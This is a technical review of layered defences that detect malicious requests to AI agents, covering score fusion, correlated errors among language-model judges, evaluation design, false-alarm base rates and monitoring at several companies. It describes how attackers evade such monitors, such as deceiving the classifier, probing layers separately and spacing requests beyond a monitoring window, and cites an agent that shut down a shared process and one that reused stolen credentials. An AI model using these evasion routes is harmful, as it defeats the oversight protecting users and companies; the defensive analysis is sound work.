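The combining rule is equivalent to a weighted sum. *Distributed Detection and Estimation in Wireless Sensor Networks* (2013) shows that each signal's weight is the difference between its two values, so more reliable signals count for more. Here the weights are 4.19 for the rules, 4.68 for the classifier and 2.94 for the baseline.

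Suppose one request in 200 is malicious and a missed attack does as much harm as 100 needless reviews. The software then flags a request if its total is at least ln(199/100), or 0.69. The total is 1.20 if only the rules fire and 1.69 if only the classifier fires, so the software flags the request in either case. If only the baseline fires, the total is just below zero and the request runs. When the classifier doesn't fire, the calculation treats that as strong evidence that the request is harmless, which is correct for ordinary attacks.

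According to *Decision Fusion in Wireless Networks* (2026), the rule is optimal when signals are fixed and independent within each class and their error rates are known. An attacker who manipulates the classifier changes its recall without the operator knowing. The software still subtracts 1.85 when the classifier raises no alarm, although it should now subtract only 0.05. The system catches 46 percent of attacks with these outdated values. With the correct ones, a baseline alarm alone would bring the score to 1.75, and the system would catch 70 percent at the same false-positive rate.

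*A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025) describes an approach for an operator who can't estimate how common attacks are or what they cost, which is to fix an acceptable false-positive rate and maximise recall at that rate. But choosing the best combination of unequal signals generally requires knowing the recall of each one. The operator can measure false positives on its own harmless traffic, but recall depends on what attackers do next. *Decision Fusion with Unknown Sensor Detection Probability* (2013) deals with a similar case, in which the false-positive rate is known but recall is not.

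A simple precaution is to add zero to the score when the classifier raises no alarm. As with the risk floor, the classifier can then add suspicion but can't remove it. A baseline alarm now totals 2.30 − 0.50 = 1.80, and any single alarm is enough to flag a request, so the likelihood-ratio rule reduces to any-of.

### The Sentinel Agents experiment

Gosmar and Dahl (2026), in *Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems*, compared several of these arrangements on the same data. A Sentinel Agent monitors messages between AI agents and reports suspicious ones to a Coordinator, which can cut off the sender. In the November 2026 version, they tested a prototype on 1,000 synthetic messages, written by a language model from a different family than the two models being tested.

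Half of the messages are attacks: 200 prompt injections, 100 attempts to extract data, 100 hallucinations (false or unsupported claims, or prompts meant to produce them), 50 misuses of tools and 50 identity attacks. The harmless half is deliberately hard to classify and includes authorised data exports and messages that quote attacks. Two people independently labelled a sample of 100 messages, and each agreed with the intended attack-or-harmless label on at least 98.

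The prototype has three detectors:

- four text patterns for well-known attack phrases
- a behavioural check for bursts of messages, repeated probing and abnormal message length
- a language model that gives each message five risk scores, one per type of attack, and flags it at 0.7 for prompt injection or 0.5 for any other type

The rules alone caught 130 of the 500 attacks and flagged 50 harmless messages, for an F1 of 0.38. The behavioural check alone caught 28 attacks with no false alarms, for an F1 of 0.11. The table shows the results for the language models, alone and in combination.

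| Arrangement | Gemma 4 12B: caught / false alarms | F1 | Qwen3 8B: caught / false alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 419 / 57 | 0.86 | 217 / 11 | 0.60 |
| Any of the three (OR) | 419 / 84 | 0.84 | 276 / 58 | 0.66 |
| Rules and model both (AND) | 130 / 23 | 0.40 | 99 / 3 | 0.33 |
| Majority of the three | 158 / 23 | 0.46 | 99 / 3 | 0.33 |
| Cascade | 419 / 57 | 0.86 | 232 / 23 | 0.62 |

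The majority vote missed 261 of the 419 attacks that Gemma caught, because neither the rules nor the behavioural check flagged them. The AND combination missed even more, because the rules missed every attack of medium or high difficulty.

Combining the layers with OR caught no more attacks than Gemma alone and added 27 false alarms. If the rules and Gemma had made independent errors, together they would have caught about 440 attacks. They caught 419, because Gemma had already caught every attack that matched a pattern. Qwen missed more of the easy attacks, so adding the rules and the behavioural check caught another 59, but it also added 47 false alarms.

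In the cascade, only two of the four patterns could flag a message on their own, and the model decided everything else. Gosmar and Dahl chose those two based on the patterns' wording, before looking at any counts. With Gemma, the cascade matched the model alone and avoided the extra false alarms of OR. It also flagged 89 messages without calling the model, which saves time because Gemma took over nine seconds per message on a laptop and the rules took a fraction of a millisecond.

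The experiment puts rules and behavioural checks at a greater disadvantage than normal use would. The difficulty levels largely reflect whether an attack contains the phrases the rules look for, and many harmless messages include those phrases by design. Nearly all conversations consist of a single message, so a behavioural check has little to compare. Nobody tried to manipulate the classifiers, so the results show how each combination performs on ordinary attacks, but not when the model is deceived.

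Gosmar and Dahl therefore also tested the rules and the behavioural check on 100 longer conversations, half of them adversarial. The rules caught 23 of the 50 attacks and the behavioural check caught 40. Together they caught all 50, because the rules caught every case where the attacker switched sender and the behavioural check caught the rest. But the behavioural check also flagged all 25 conversations in which someone had a legitimate reason to repeat a question.

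Gosmar and Dahl conclude that the behavioural check should inform the language model or the Coordinator rather than decide alone. If an attacker can deceive the model, the Coordinator is the safer recipient, because the model could dismiss the warning. Their check applies the same fixed limits to every sender. A baseline for each sender might recognise those who often repeat questions, though Gosmar and Dahl did not test one.

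### Calibrating the threshold

Qwen's low recall came largely from its thresholds. Gosmar and Dahl split the messages in half, keeping each conversation together, and multiplied all of a model's thresholds by one factor. They chose the factor with the best F1 on one half and tested it on the other. For Qwen the factor was 0.60, which lowers the thresholds of 0.7 and 0.5 to 0.42 and 0.30.

| Model and thresholds | Recall | False-positive rate | F1 |
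|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, default | 40% | 1.6% | 0.56 |
| Qwen3, calibrated | 69% | 4.1% | 0.80 |
| Gemma 4, default | 85% | 9.8% | 0.88 |
| Gemma 4, calibrated | 90% | 13.9% | 0.89 |

Calibrating Qwen helped far more than adding the rules and the behavioural check, and caused fewer false alarms. An operator should therefore calibrate the classifier before deciding whether to add another detector.

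However, half of these messages were attacks. On real traffic, where attacks are much rarer, maximising F1 would usually favour a higher threshold. The cost formula given earlier or a fixed false-positive rate is a better basis for choosing the threshold.

A calibrated threshold also applies to only one version of one model. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) reports a test of several language models that check AI agents' actions. Yang requested Claude Opus 5 for 112 batches of cases, but the service used Opus 4.8 for 50 of them. For 36 of those 50, the only sign of the switch was a field that records which model answered. An operator who doesn't log that field may be applying thresholds chosen for another model.

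### When the errors are not independent

If two checks tend to miss the same attacks, multiplying their miss rates makes the combination look better than it is. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact formula for two checks that receive the same input:

Pr(both miss) = m₁m₂ + ρ · √( m₁(1 − m₁) · m₂(1 − m₂) ),

where m₁ and m₂ are the miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the misses. In the illustration, the classifier misses 15 percent of attacks and the baseline misses 50 percent. If the misses are independent, both checks miss 7.5 percent. With a correlation of 0.3, they miss 12.9 percent. At 0.42, the highest correlation these miss rates allow, the baseline misses everything that the classifier misses and adds nothing.

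Yang measured this correlation by testing a set of 174 text patterns and four language models on 1,119 actions proposed by AI agents, 560 of which should have been blocked. The patterns missed 13.4 percent of the bad actions and one model missed 10.5 percent. If their errors were independent, both would have missed the same action 1.4 percent of the time, and the measured rate was 1.3 percent. For two language models that each missed 10.5 percent, independent errors would have given a joint miss rate of 1.1 percent, but the measured rate was 5.2 percent.

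To compare pairs with different miss rates, Yang calculates how many independent checks a combination is worth:

n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g),

where g is the geometric mean of the individual miss rates. For the two language models, n is ln 0.052 / ln 0.105, or 1.3. When an escalation to a person counted as a miss, pairs of language models were worth 1.2 to 1.4 independent checks. The patterns plus one model were worth 1.9 to 2.1. Choosing models from different companies made little difference.

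A check's own accuracy was also a poor guide to its value in a combination. Adding patterns for cloud services lowered the rule set's miss rate from 13.9 to 11.1 percent, but the new patterns caught none of the attacks that three language models had all missed. They only caught attacks that the models detected easily.

Yang does not claim that rules and language models fail independently. The study detected no correlation between their errors, but had too little data to rule one out. On another team's test set, the errors were only about halfway between fully dependent and independent. The rules missed 53 percent of a set of cloud and database actions, so a combination can have nearly independent errors and still miss a lot. No attacker in the study adapted to the checks, and the rules matched text patterns rather than checking facts such as a record count.

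Such measurements depend on how escalations are counted. One model in the study answered "review" for 47 of the 560 bad actions, so its miss rate was 1.4 percent if a review counted as a catch and 9.8 percent if it didn't. Five of the study's conclusions changed with this choice. In a system without reviewers, those answers should count as misses.

### Do more language models help?

If one model can be deceived, several models might seem safer. For k models with an average error correlation of ρ, a standard formula for the number of independent votes is

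k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.391 among nine language models, which makes them worth 2.18 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1 percent), compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. The formula approaches 1/ρ as the number of models, k, grows, so even a thousand models with this correlation would be worth fewer than 2.6 votes.

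The ten models in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) provided as much evidence as 3.51 independent votes. Using different model families, prompt styles or training runs did not remove the shared errors. Two models that differed only in their random training seed had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Neither panel scored the risk of requests, so the exact figures may not carry over, but Yang found a similar pattern among models that judge risky actions.

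Le, Goh and Tang (2026), in *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models*, tested panels of models on 929 prompts. The 770 harmless prompts came from public-service chatbots in Singapore, and an automated attacker generated the other 159. The software converted each model's verdict and confidence level to a score from 0 to 1, then combined the scores in a weighted sum. The team chose the weights and threshold on four-fifths of the data at a time and tested them on the rest.

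| Best arrangement | F1 |
|---|---|
| One model (GPT-5.1) | 0.880 |
| Two models | 0.896 |
| Three models | 0.901 |
| Four models | 0.899 |

Only four of the ten pairs did better than their stronger member, and all five groups of four did worse than the best three models within them. With 159 attacks, differences of one or two hundredths may be partly due to chance. The small gain has to justify two or three times as many model calls.

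Training an ensemble's members on different attacks may work better. Hassan, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Adaptable Detection of Malicious LLM Prompts via Bootstrap Aggregation*, fine-tuned a set of small classifiers, each on a different collection of attacks. For each prompt, a separate model picks the most suitable classifier and the software adds others at random. An ensemble of five reached an F1 of 0.92, higher than that of much larger guard models. But the classifiers and the selection model all read the prompt, so an attacker's wording can still affect every part of the decision.

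### Adding stages to a pipeline

Many pipelines use any-of logic, in which any stage can block a prompt. In *Efficient Jailbreak Mitigation Using Semantic Linear Classification in a Multi-Staged Pipeline*, Rao, Singh and colleagues (2025) put fast filters first and slower models later. They count a correctly allowed prompt as a success, so their figures have to be recalculated with blocked attacks as the successes to give attack recall.

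| Stage | Attacks blocked | Harmless prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Simple word-based classifier | 96.5% | 13.0% |
| Two pre-trained text classifiers | 50.6% | 5.5% |
| ShieldGemma, a guard model | 4.6% | 2.3% |

If the errors were independent, adding the two later stages to the first would raise recall from 96.5 to 98.4 percent, but it would also raise the false-positive rate from 13.0 to 19.6 percent. Correlated misses would make the gain in recall smaller. The word-based classifier also had an advantage, because its training data came from the same collection as the test data.

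Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an old open model with weak safety training, against attackers who knew the defences. One of them, a guard model, cut the attack success rate from 74 to 3 percent. Another lowered it to 65 percent, and the other five made no measurable difference. Against a second kind of attack, the guard model let 19 percent through.

They also compared the complete system with a prediction based on testing each safeguard separately. Wherever the data were precise enough to tell, more attacks succeeded than predicted. The system also refused 83 percent of harmless test prompts, compared with a predicted 60 percent. Such predictions fail partly because a safeguard can change the prompt before the next one receives it, and partly because separate tests use different attack text against each safeguard, whereas a single text has to pass all of them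 in the complete system. An operator therefore has to measure the rates of both missed attacks and wrongly refused prompts on the complete system.

### Keeping the layers hard to tell apart

Published attacks have defeated layered safeguards by targeting the layers separately. *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2026) recommends making refusals look the same whichever layer caused them, and running every stage even after an early one has flagged the request, because a faster refusal reveals which layer was responsible. It also recommends that developers restrict access to the safeguard models, avoid publishing closely related models, and make the safeguards different from public models, for instance by training them on private data.

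For the company in the example, every blocked export should produce the same message after a similar delay, whether the rule, the classifier or the baseline fired. The internal log can still record all three signals, because reviewers need them. Running every stage gives up most of a cascade's savings, at least for flagged requests. If attacks are rare and the false-positive rate is low, the company flags only a small share of its traffic, and the extra computation is modest.

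## How well do layered defences work in tests and in use?

The error rates in the record-export example are invented. Some real rates are available from published tests, mostly for attackers who don't adapt to the defence. Companies that run layered defences have published some alarm counts, but hardly anything about the attacks they missed.

### What a sound test needs

The simulated attacker should know every layer and try to get past all of them at once. In the export example, the thief would word the request well, stay under 500 records and keep to the account owner's habits. If testers tune only the wording, the request may still ask for 400 records, and they will count the catch as a success for the baseline even though the attacker made no effort to avoid it.

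Comparing the recall of two arrangements is fair only if they have the same false-positive rate. With the rates from the illustration, adding the baseline to the classifier under any-of logic raises recall from 85 to 92.5 percent, but it also raises the false-positive rate from 5 to 9.75 percent. Testers can make the comparison fair by lowering the classifier's threshold until it alone flags 9.75 percent of harmless requests, then measuring its recall again. The baseline's advantage may then be smaller than 7.5 percentage points.

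Measuring a low false-positive rate takes a lot of harmless data. If a detector raises no false alarms on n harmless requests, the upper limit on its false-positive rate, at 95 percent confidence, is about 3/n. The Sentinel Agents experiment used 500 harmless messages, so it couldn't have shown a rate below about 0.6 percent, even for a detector that made no mistakes.

The test also needs a history for each user. With a half-life of 30 days, after 30 days half of a new baseline's average comes from the user's own behaviour and half from the starting value. After 90 days, seven-eighths comes from the user's behaviour.

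Recall also doesn't measure how long detection takes, because an attack counts as caught whether the alarm comes after the first export or the hundredth. Testers should also report how many records have left before the first alarm. If the alarm comes an hour late in the earlier example, the attacker has already exported 840 records through 30 requests for 28 records each.

### Removing a layer, or fixing its answer

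Testers usually measure what one layer contributes by switching it off and counting the attacks that now get through. This works for any-of logic, where any layer can block a request. In a cascade the result is harder to interpret, because another layer or a default rule must decide the requests that the missing layer would have decided, and that choice affects the count.

In *Deletion Is Not Substitution*, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) tested BARBICAN, their own gateway for the tool calls of AI agents, on 25,000 prompts, half of them attacks. Its early stages decide the clear cases and pass borderline inputs to a small classifier, which received 7,453 of the prompts. Switching the classifier off changed between 12 and 674 decisions, depending on what the gateway then did with the borderline inputs.

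They then left the classifier in place but made it give the same answer every time. If it called every borderline input harmless, the gateway would release only 152 of them, all attacks, because its other rules block the rest regardless of the classifier's answer. With the classifier's real answers, the gateway released 12. By these figures, a perfect classifier would correct at most 12 decisions in 25,000. The gateway's results hardly changed when the team substituted a much stronger classifier.

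Fixing the classifier's answer at "harmless" is also an easy way to test the effect of manipulation, because it simulates an attacker who deceives the classifier every time. The company can set every risk score to zero, rerun its test attacks and see what the rules and the baseline catch on their own. In the illustration, they caught 70 percent of attacks under any-of and 20 percent under two-of-three. As long as a low score can't cancel another layer's alarm, manipulating the classifier alone can't reduce recall on those attacks below this result.

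Few developers seem to have tested a layered defence by holding one layer's answer fixed. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş examined 19 layered defences against prompt injection. Sixteen of the evaluations removed or isolated components, but none held a layer's answer fixed or reported how many of the inputs reaching a later stage were attacks.

### What the published tests leave out

Several of the studies described earlier meet some of these requirements.

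| Test | Attacker adapts to the defence | History for each user | Parts tested separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gosmar and Dahl | No | No, same limits for every sender | Yes |
| Yang | No | No | Yes |
| Alotaibi and Ahmed | Yes | No | Yes |
| Du and colleagues | Yes, on the telecom tasks | No, history by type of task | Yes, added in groups |
| Yu and colleagues | No | No, one shared profile | Yes, by group of features |
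| Alghamdi and colleagues | No | Yes | With and without the history |

None of the six includes both an adaptive attacker and a history for each user, so they cannot show how much a personal baseline helps once an attacker has deceived the classifier.

Two studies from November 2026 come closer. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) uses tasks from AgentDojo, one of the test sets in the RATION study. An AgentDojo run has only three to five tool calls, too few to learn a user's habits, so the team chained tasks into sessions of about 51 calls. Each of the twelve simulated users has a personal mix of email, calendar and file tasks, and 24 harmless sessions for training.

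In the "splice" attack, which represents a stolen account, the tasks switch partway through to those of the user with the most different habits. In "drift", the mix of tasks changes gradually. In "hijack", which represents an agent misled by planted text, one or two tasks contain a successful or attempted prompt injection. All three attacks follow fixed recipes, so an attacker who watches for alarms and adjusts could be harder to detect.

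The behavioural detector in this study starts scoring only at the 20th event of a session, so it covered 61 percent of events. In a first run with sessions of about 20 calls, it covered 10 percent. It cannot detect an attack that finishes within 19 calls, however long the user's history is.

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) comes closest in design to a joint test. Its baselines flag a person's first use of a device or dataset and unusual volumes of activity. Other detectors examine hourly activity, the order of events and the links between accounts, and a further step accumulates the evidence for each identity. The study also covers triage by a language model and adversarial evasion. Triage means sorting alarms, so a good result there would apply only partly to a model that scores requests. For the export example, the figure that matters is the share of attacks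 the baselines still catch after an attacker has misled the model.

### How many alarms are real?

Suppose the company handles 100,000 requests a day and 10 of them are malicious. If π is the share of malicious requests, r the recall and F the false-positive rate, Bayes' rule gives the share of alarms that are real:

Pr( malicious | alarm ) = πr / ( πr + (1 − π)F ).

The next table applies this to two of the combinations from the illustration, and assumes five minutes of review per alarm.

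| | Two-of-three | Any-of |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | 0.35% | 10.7% |
| Attacks flagged per day | 6.25 | 9.55 |
| False alarms per day | about 350 | about 10,700 |
| Real alarms | one in 57 | one in about 1,120 |
| Review time per day | 30 hours | 892 hours |

Two-of-three needs about four full-time reviewers and any-of more than a hundred.

Axelsson made this argument about network security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* in 2000. He imagined a small installation that logs a million records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which leaves traces in ten records. Even a detector that catches all of those records needs a false-positive rate of one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. That share depends far more on the false-positive rate than on recall. It falls only to 58 percent if recall drops to 70 percent, but to about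 2 percent if the false-positive rate rises to one in 1,000.

Studies of power stations, paper mills and large ships suggest that most operators lose faith in a device well before half of its alarms are false. Axelsson relied on these studies after finding no experiments on computer security staff. He also recalls old advice to burglars to break in during working hours, when guards are used to false alarms. A data thief could similarly wait for the end of the quarter, when many employees run large exports.

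The two-of-three rule would need a false-positive rate of about 0.006 percent, 1/56 of its rate in the illustration, for half of the alarms to be real. To show that it had achieved this rate, the company would have to run about 48,000 harmless requests without a false alarm.

Limited review time can also reverse the ranking of the two combinations. Suppose reviewers can read 360 alarms a day, and the software releases any request they don't reach. Under two-of-three, they read every alarm and see about six attacks a day. Under any-of, they read one alarm in 30 and, if they choose at random, see one attack every three days. Two-of-three still does better when someone manipulates the classifier, with reviewers seeing 2.5 attacks a day, compared with one every four days under any-of.

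The company can avoid this loss if reviewers start with the requests that set off two or three alarms, and the software requires a fresh login when a request sets off only one. The login stops many thieves who have a stolen password, but it doesn't stop the account's owner.

### What Snowflake and Uber found

Snowflake, which stores and analyses other companies' data, runs a detector on its own staff's AI agents. A language model screens each session, and a more careful stage examines the sessions it flags. In one review of 610 flagged sessions, Snowflake confirmed 21 detections and listed 2 more as candidates. Reviewers needed more context for 26, and the other 561 were authorised work. The confirmed detections made up 3.4 percent of the flagged sessions, and would make up only 8 percent if all 28 open cases were real.

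Most of the false alarms came from work that resembles an attack, such as security reviews and permission checks. Snowflake doesn't present the result as the detector's accuracy in production, because the detector selected the sessions for review. For the same reason, the review can't show how many dangerous sessions the detector missed.

A second account by Snowflake is more favourable. The company analyses about 18,000 agent sessions a day and flags fewer than 0.2 percent of them, or under 36. In a trial on about 12,000 sessions by engineers, the detector flagged three people. One case was a real problem, in which an agent had shut down a process for every user of a shared workspace. The other two were ordinary software development. Three language models also reviewed every session, flagged or not, and people settled the cases where the models disagreed. Snowflake does not report how many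 cases were missed, and if all three models missed the same problem, there would have been no disagreement for people to settle.

Context made the largest difference. In a trial with about 6,000 sessions of authorised attack testing, the detector initially found risky activity by every participant, but raised no alerts once it took the authorisation into account. It would presumably also treat a thief's activity on a stolen tester's account as authorised.

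Uber has run a comparable system for more than ten months, on over 7,200 computers and more than 10,000 agent sessions a day. It uses two tiers of language models and no per-user baseline. *ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system found hundreds of passwords and access keys that employees had accidentally exposed. A later filter for such leaks was correct 97.2 percent of the time. These results were measured in real use, but they concern accidental leaks, and it is easier to recognise a password than to judge what someone intends.

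The evidence on attacks comes from a benchmark of 42 malicious and 260 harmless tasks, in which ADR caught 67 percent of the attacks and raised no false alarms. But 260 harmless tasks are too few to rule out a false-positive rate of 1.1 percent, which would mean about 115 false alarms a day at Uber's volume. The system collects its data once an hour, so it mostly detects what has already happened, though one filter blocks leaked credentials immediately.

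### Monitoring across requests at Anthropic and OpenAI

Developers of language models have started to look for patterns across requests from many customers. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that the most sophisticated misuse can spread over many sessions and accounts, and that stolen credentials are hard to detect without watching for abnormal behaviour. The company's system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, analyses a rolling window of traffic and sends flags to the customer.

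The public beta opened on 23 November 2026, according to Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026). It covers requests through Anthropic's main programming interface, but doesn't automatically cover data that other features store, such as uploaded files. Business Standard's *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* describes occasional 15-minute scans of stored data. Anthropic also receives an alert, but not access to the related data.

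Anthropic has published no detection or false-alarm rates for the system. The case for it is based on known attacks. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* cites an operation against roughly 50 organisations, in which an AI agent kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. The example doesn't show how often the new system would detect such an operation. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) notes that Anthropic doesn't disclose the window's length. An attacker who spaces requests further apart than the window would leave no pattern inside it.

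OpenAI is testing a similar system, Private Safety Processing. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) cites repeated probing of safeguards and coordination between accounts as reasons for the system, but it doesn't report any measured results either.

OpenAI already acts on the behaviour of whole accounts. After many risky requests about cybersecurity or biology, it may temporarily run slower checks on every request from the account, whatever its subject. *Cybersecurity checks* describes thresholds of suspicious activity above which a customer temporarily loses access to certain models. OpenAI acknowledges that the system may occasionally flag legitimate security work and expects the checks to affect only a small portion of traffic, but gives no figure. The thresholds are based on the number of suspicious requests, and nothing in the description suggests that OpenAI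 also compares requests with what is normal for the user, so someone whose requests all score low would not reach the thresholds.

### Who gets the false alarms?

If 1,000 employees each make 100 requests a day, a false-positive rate of 0.35 percent would interrupt about 30 percent of them at least once a day, assuming the errors are spread evenly. At 10.7 percent, it would interrupt practically everyone. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), which is about finding unapproved AI agents on company computers, argues that a false alarm takes up a few minutes of a security analyst's time, but users lose trust in the detector when false alarms interrupt them directly.

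Some accounts will cause more errors than others. Suppose an employee exports 20 records on most days, but 300 for a report on the last of each month's 21 working days. Reviewers approve the export each time, and the software includes it in the baseline. With λ = 0.1 and k = 3, the limit falls to about 120 records by the next report, so the software flags that export too. This employee gets 12 false alarms a year, while a colleague with steady exports gets about one every three years. The day after a report, the limit is about 320 records, so the account that causes the most false alarms also lets a thief export the most records without being flagged.

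People who change jobs, return from leave or cover for a colleague have the same problem. A separate baseline for report days would fix the monthly case, but someone has to notice the pattern first. The company could also record changes in duties in advance, with approval from someone other than the employee, and adjust the baseline before the first alarm.

Behaviour alone sometimes can't distinguish activity that should be flagged from activity that shouldn't. In one test in *Detecting Shadow AI*, an AI agent and an ordinary program run the same script with the same pattern of connections, and only the remote service differs. A detector that ignores the service's identity has to flag both or neither. An authorised export and a theft can look just as similar, and then only a record of who approved what can distinguish them. Snowflake draws the same conclusion from its 561 authorised sessions.

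If a business customer doesn't give OpenAI a separate identifier for each of its users, OpenAI may suspend the whole organisation over one user's behaviour. A malicious user could exploit this to lock out everyone else.

### Stored behaviour and privacy

A baseline is also a record of when people work, which files they open and whom they write to. Customers may object to such record-keeping, as businesses did after Anthropic announced in June 2026 that it would keep all prompts and responses for its most powerful models for 30 days. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards keeps the 30-day period but stores the data in the customer's own cloud storage, encrypted with the customer's keys. Exame reports that the customer's staff can't read the stored records directly either, which gives employees some protection from their employer.

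This protection makes review harder because the alerts contain neither prompts nor responses. Snowflake's reviewers needed the original request, the agent's actions and the evidence of authorisation to clear 561 sessions. A customer that wants to review alerts in the same way will need to keep its own logs, which creates a second store of sensitive data.

Deleting logs early barely weakens a numerical baseline, because the software needs only its running figures. The company can delete the daily export logs after 30 days and still detect a theft that lasts six months. But a reviewer who gets the alarm in the sixth month can check only the last 30 days of logs, and an employee who wants to contest the alarm has no older records to cite.

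Anthropic deletes the data it holds after 30 days, unless an automated system has flagged the data or the law requires Anthropic to keep it. A false alarm can therefore keep a harmless conversation in storage longer. Anthropic records every access to stored data in a log that reviewers can't alter. Such a log would also suit an employer's behavioural baseline.

### Appeals and graded responses

The harm from a false alarm depends on what the software does next. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes the mildest response as a delay while further checks run before the user sees an answer. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes sending an earlier model's high-risk traffic to a less capable model, so the user still got an answer. The export assistant could similarly release 20 of the 400 records immediately and hold the rest, or replace names with codes until someone approves the request.

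Milder responses let the company set a lower threshold, because each false alarm does less harm. In the cost formula given earlier, if the harm from a missed attack is set at 100, reducing the harm from a needless intervention from 1 to 0.1 lowers the threshold from about 0.01 to 0.001. This assumes that the milder response stops the attack just as well, but a short delay won't stop a patient attacker.

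*Cyber Safety* also announced a plan to move from account-level to request-level checks in most cases. The later *Cybersecurity checks*, which covers GPT-6 Cyber, still describes suspending users and organisations. Checks on single requests disrupt users less, but they can't detect misuse spread over many requests.

Appeals can correct some of the remaining errors. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says that trained staff assess flagged accounts in context, including behaviour over time, and that people can appeal. An appeal is much easier to write when the notice explains the reason. In *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer complains that a warning didn't say which prompt had triggered it. In *Possible False Positive Detection During a Codex Development Workflow*, a user suspects that working remotely on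 several devices led to a suspension. Both are unverified individual complaints and don't show how common such errors are.

A full explanation would conflict with the identical refusals that McKenzie and colleagues recommend, but a reviewer can ask the employee about the export without revealing which layer raised the alarm. Appeals do little good if nobody can reverse the decision. Under the rules in *Safety checks*, OpenAI blocks a user's identifier completely after a high-confidence violation and currently can't unblock it. The suspensions in *Cybersecurity checks* end after seven days, even if nobody reads the user's appeal.
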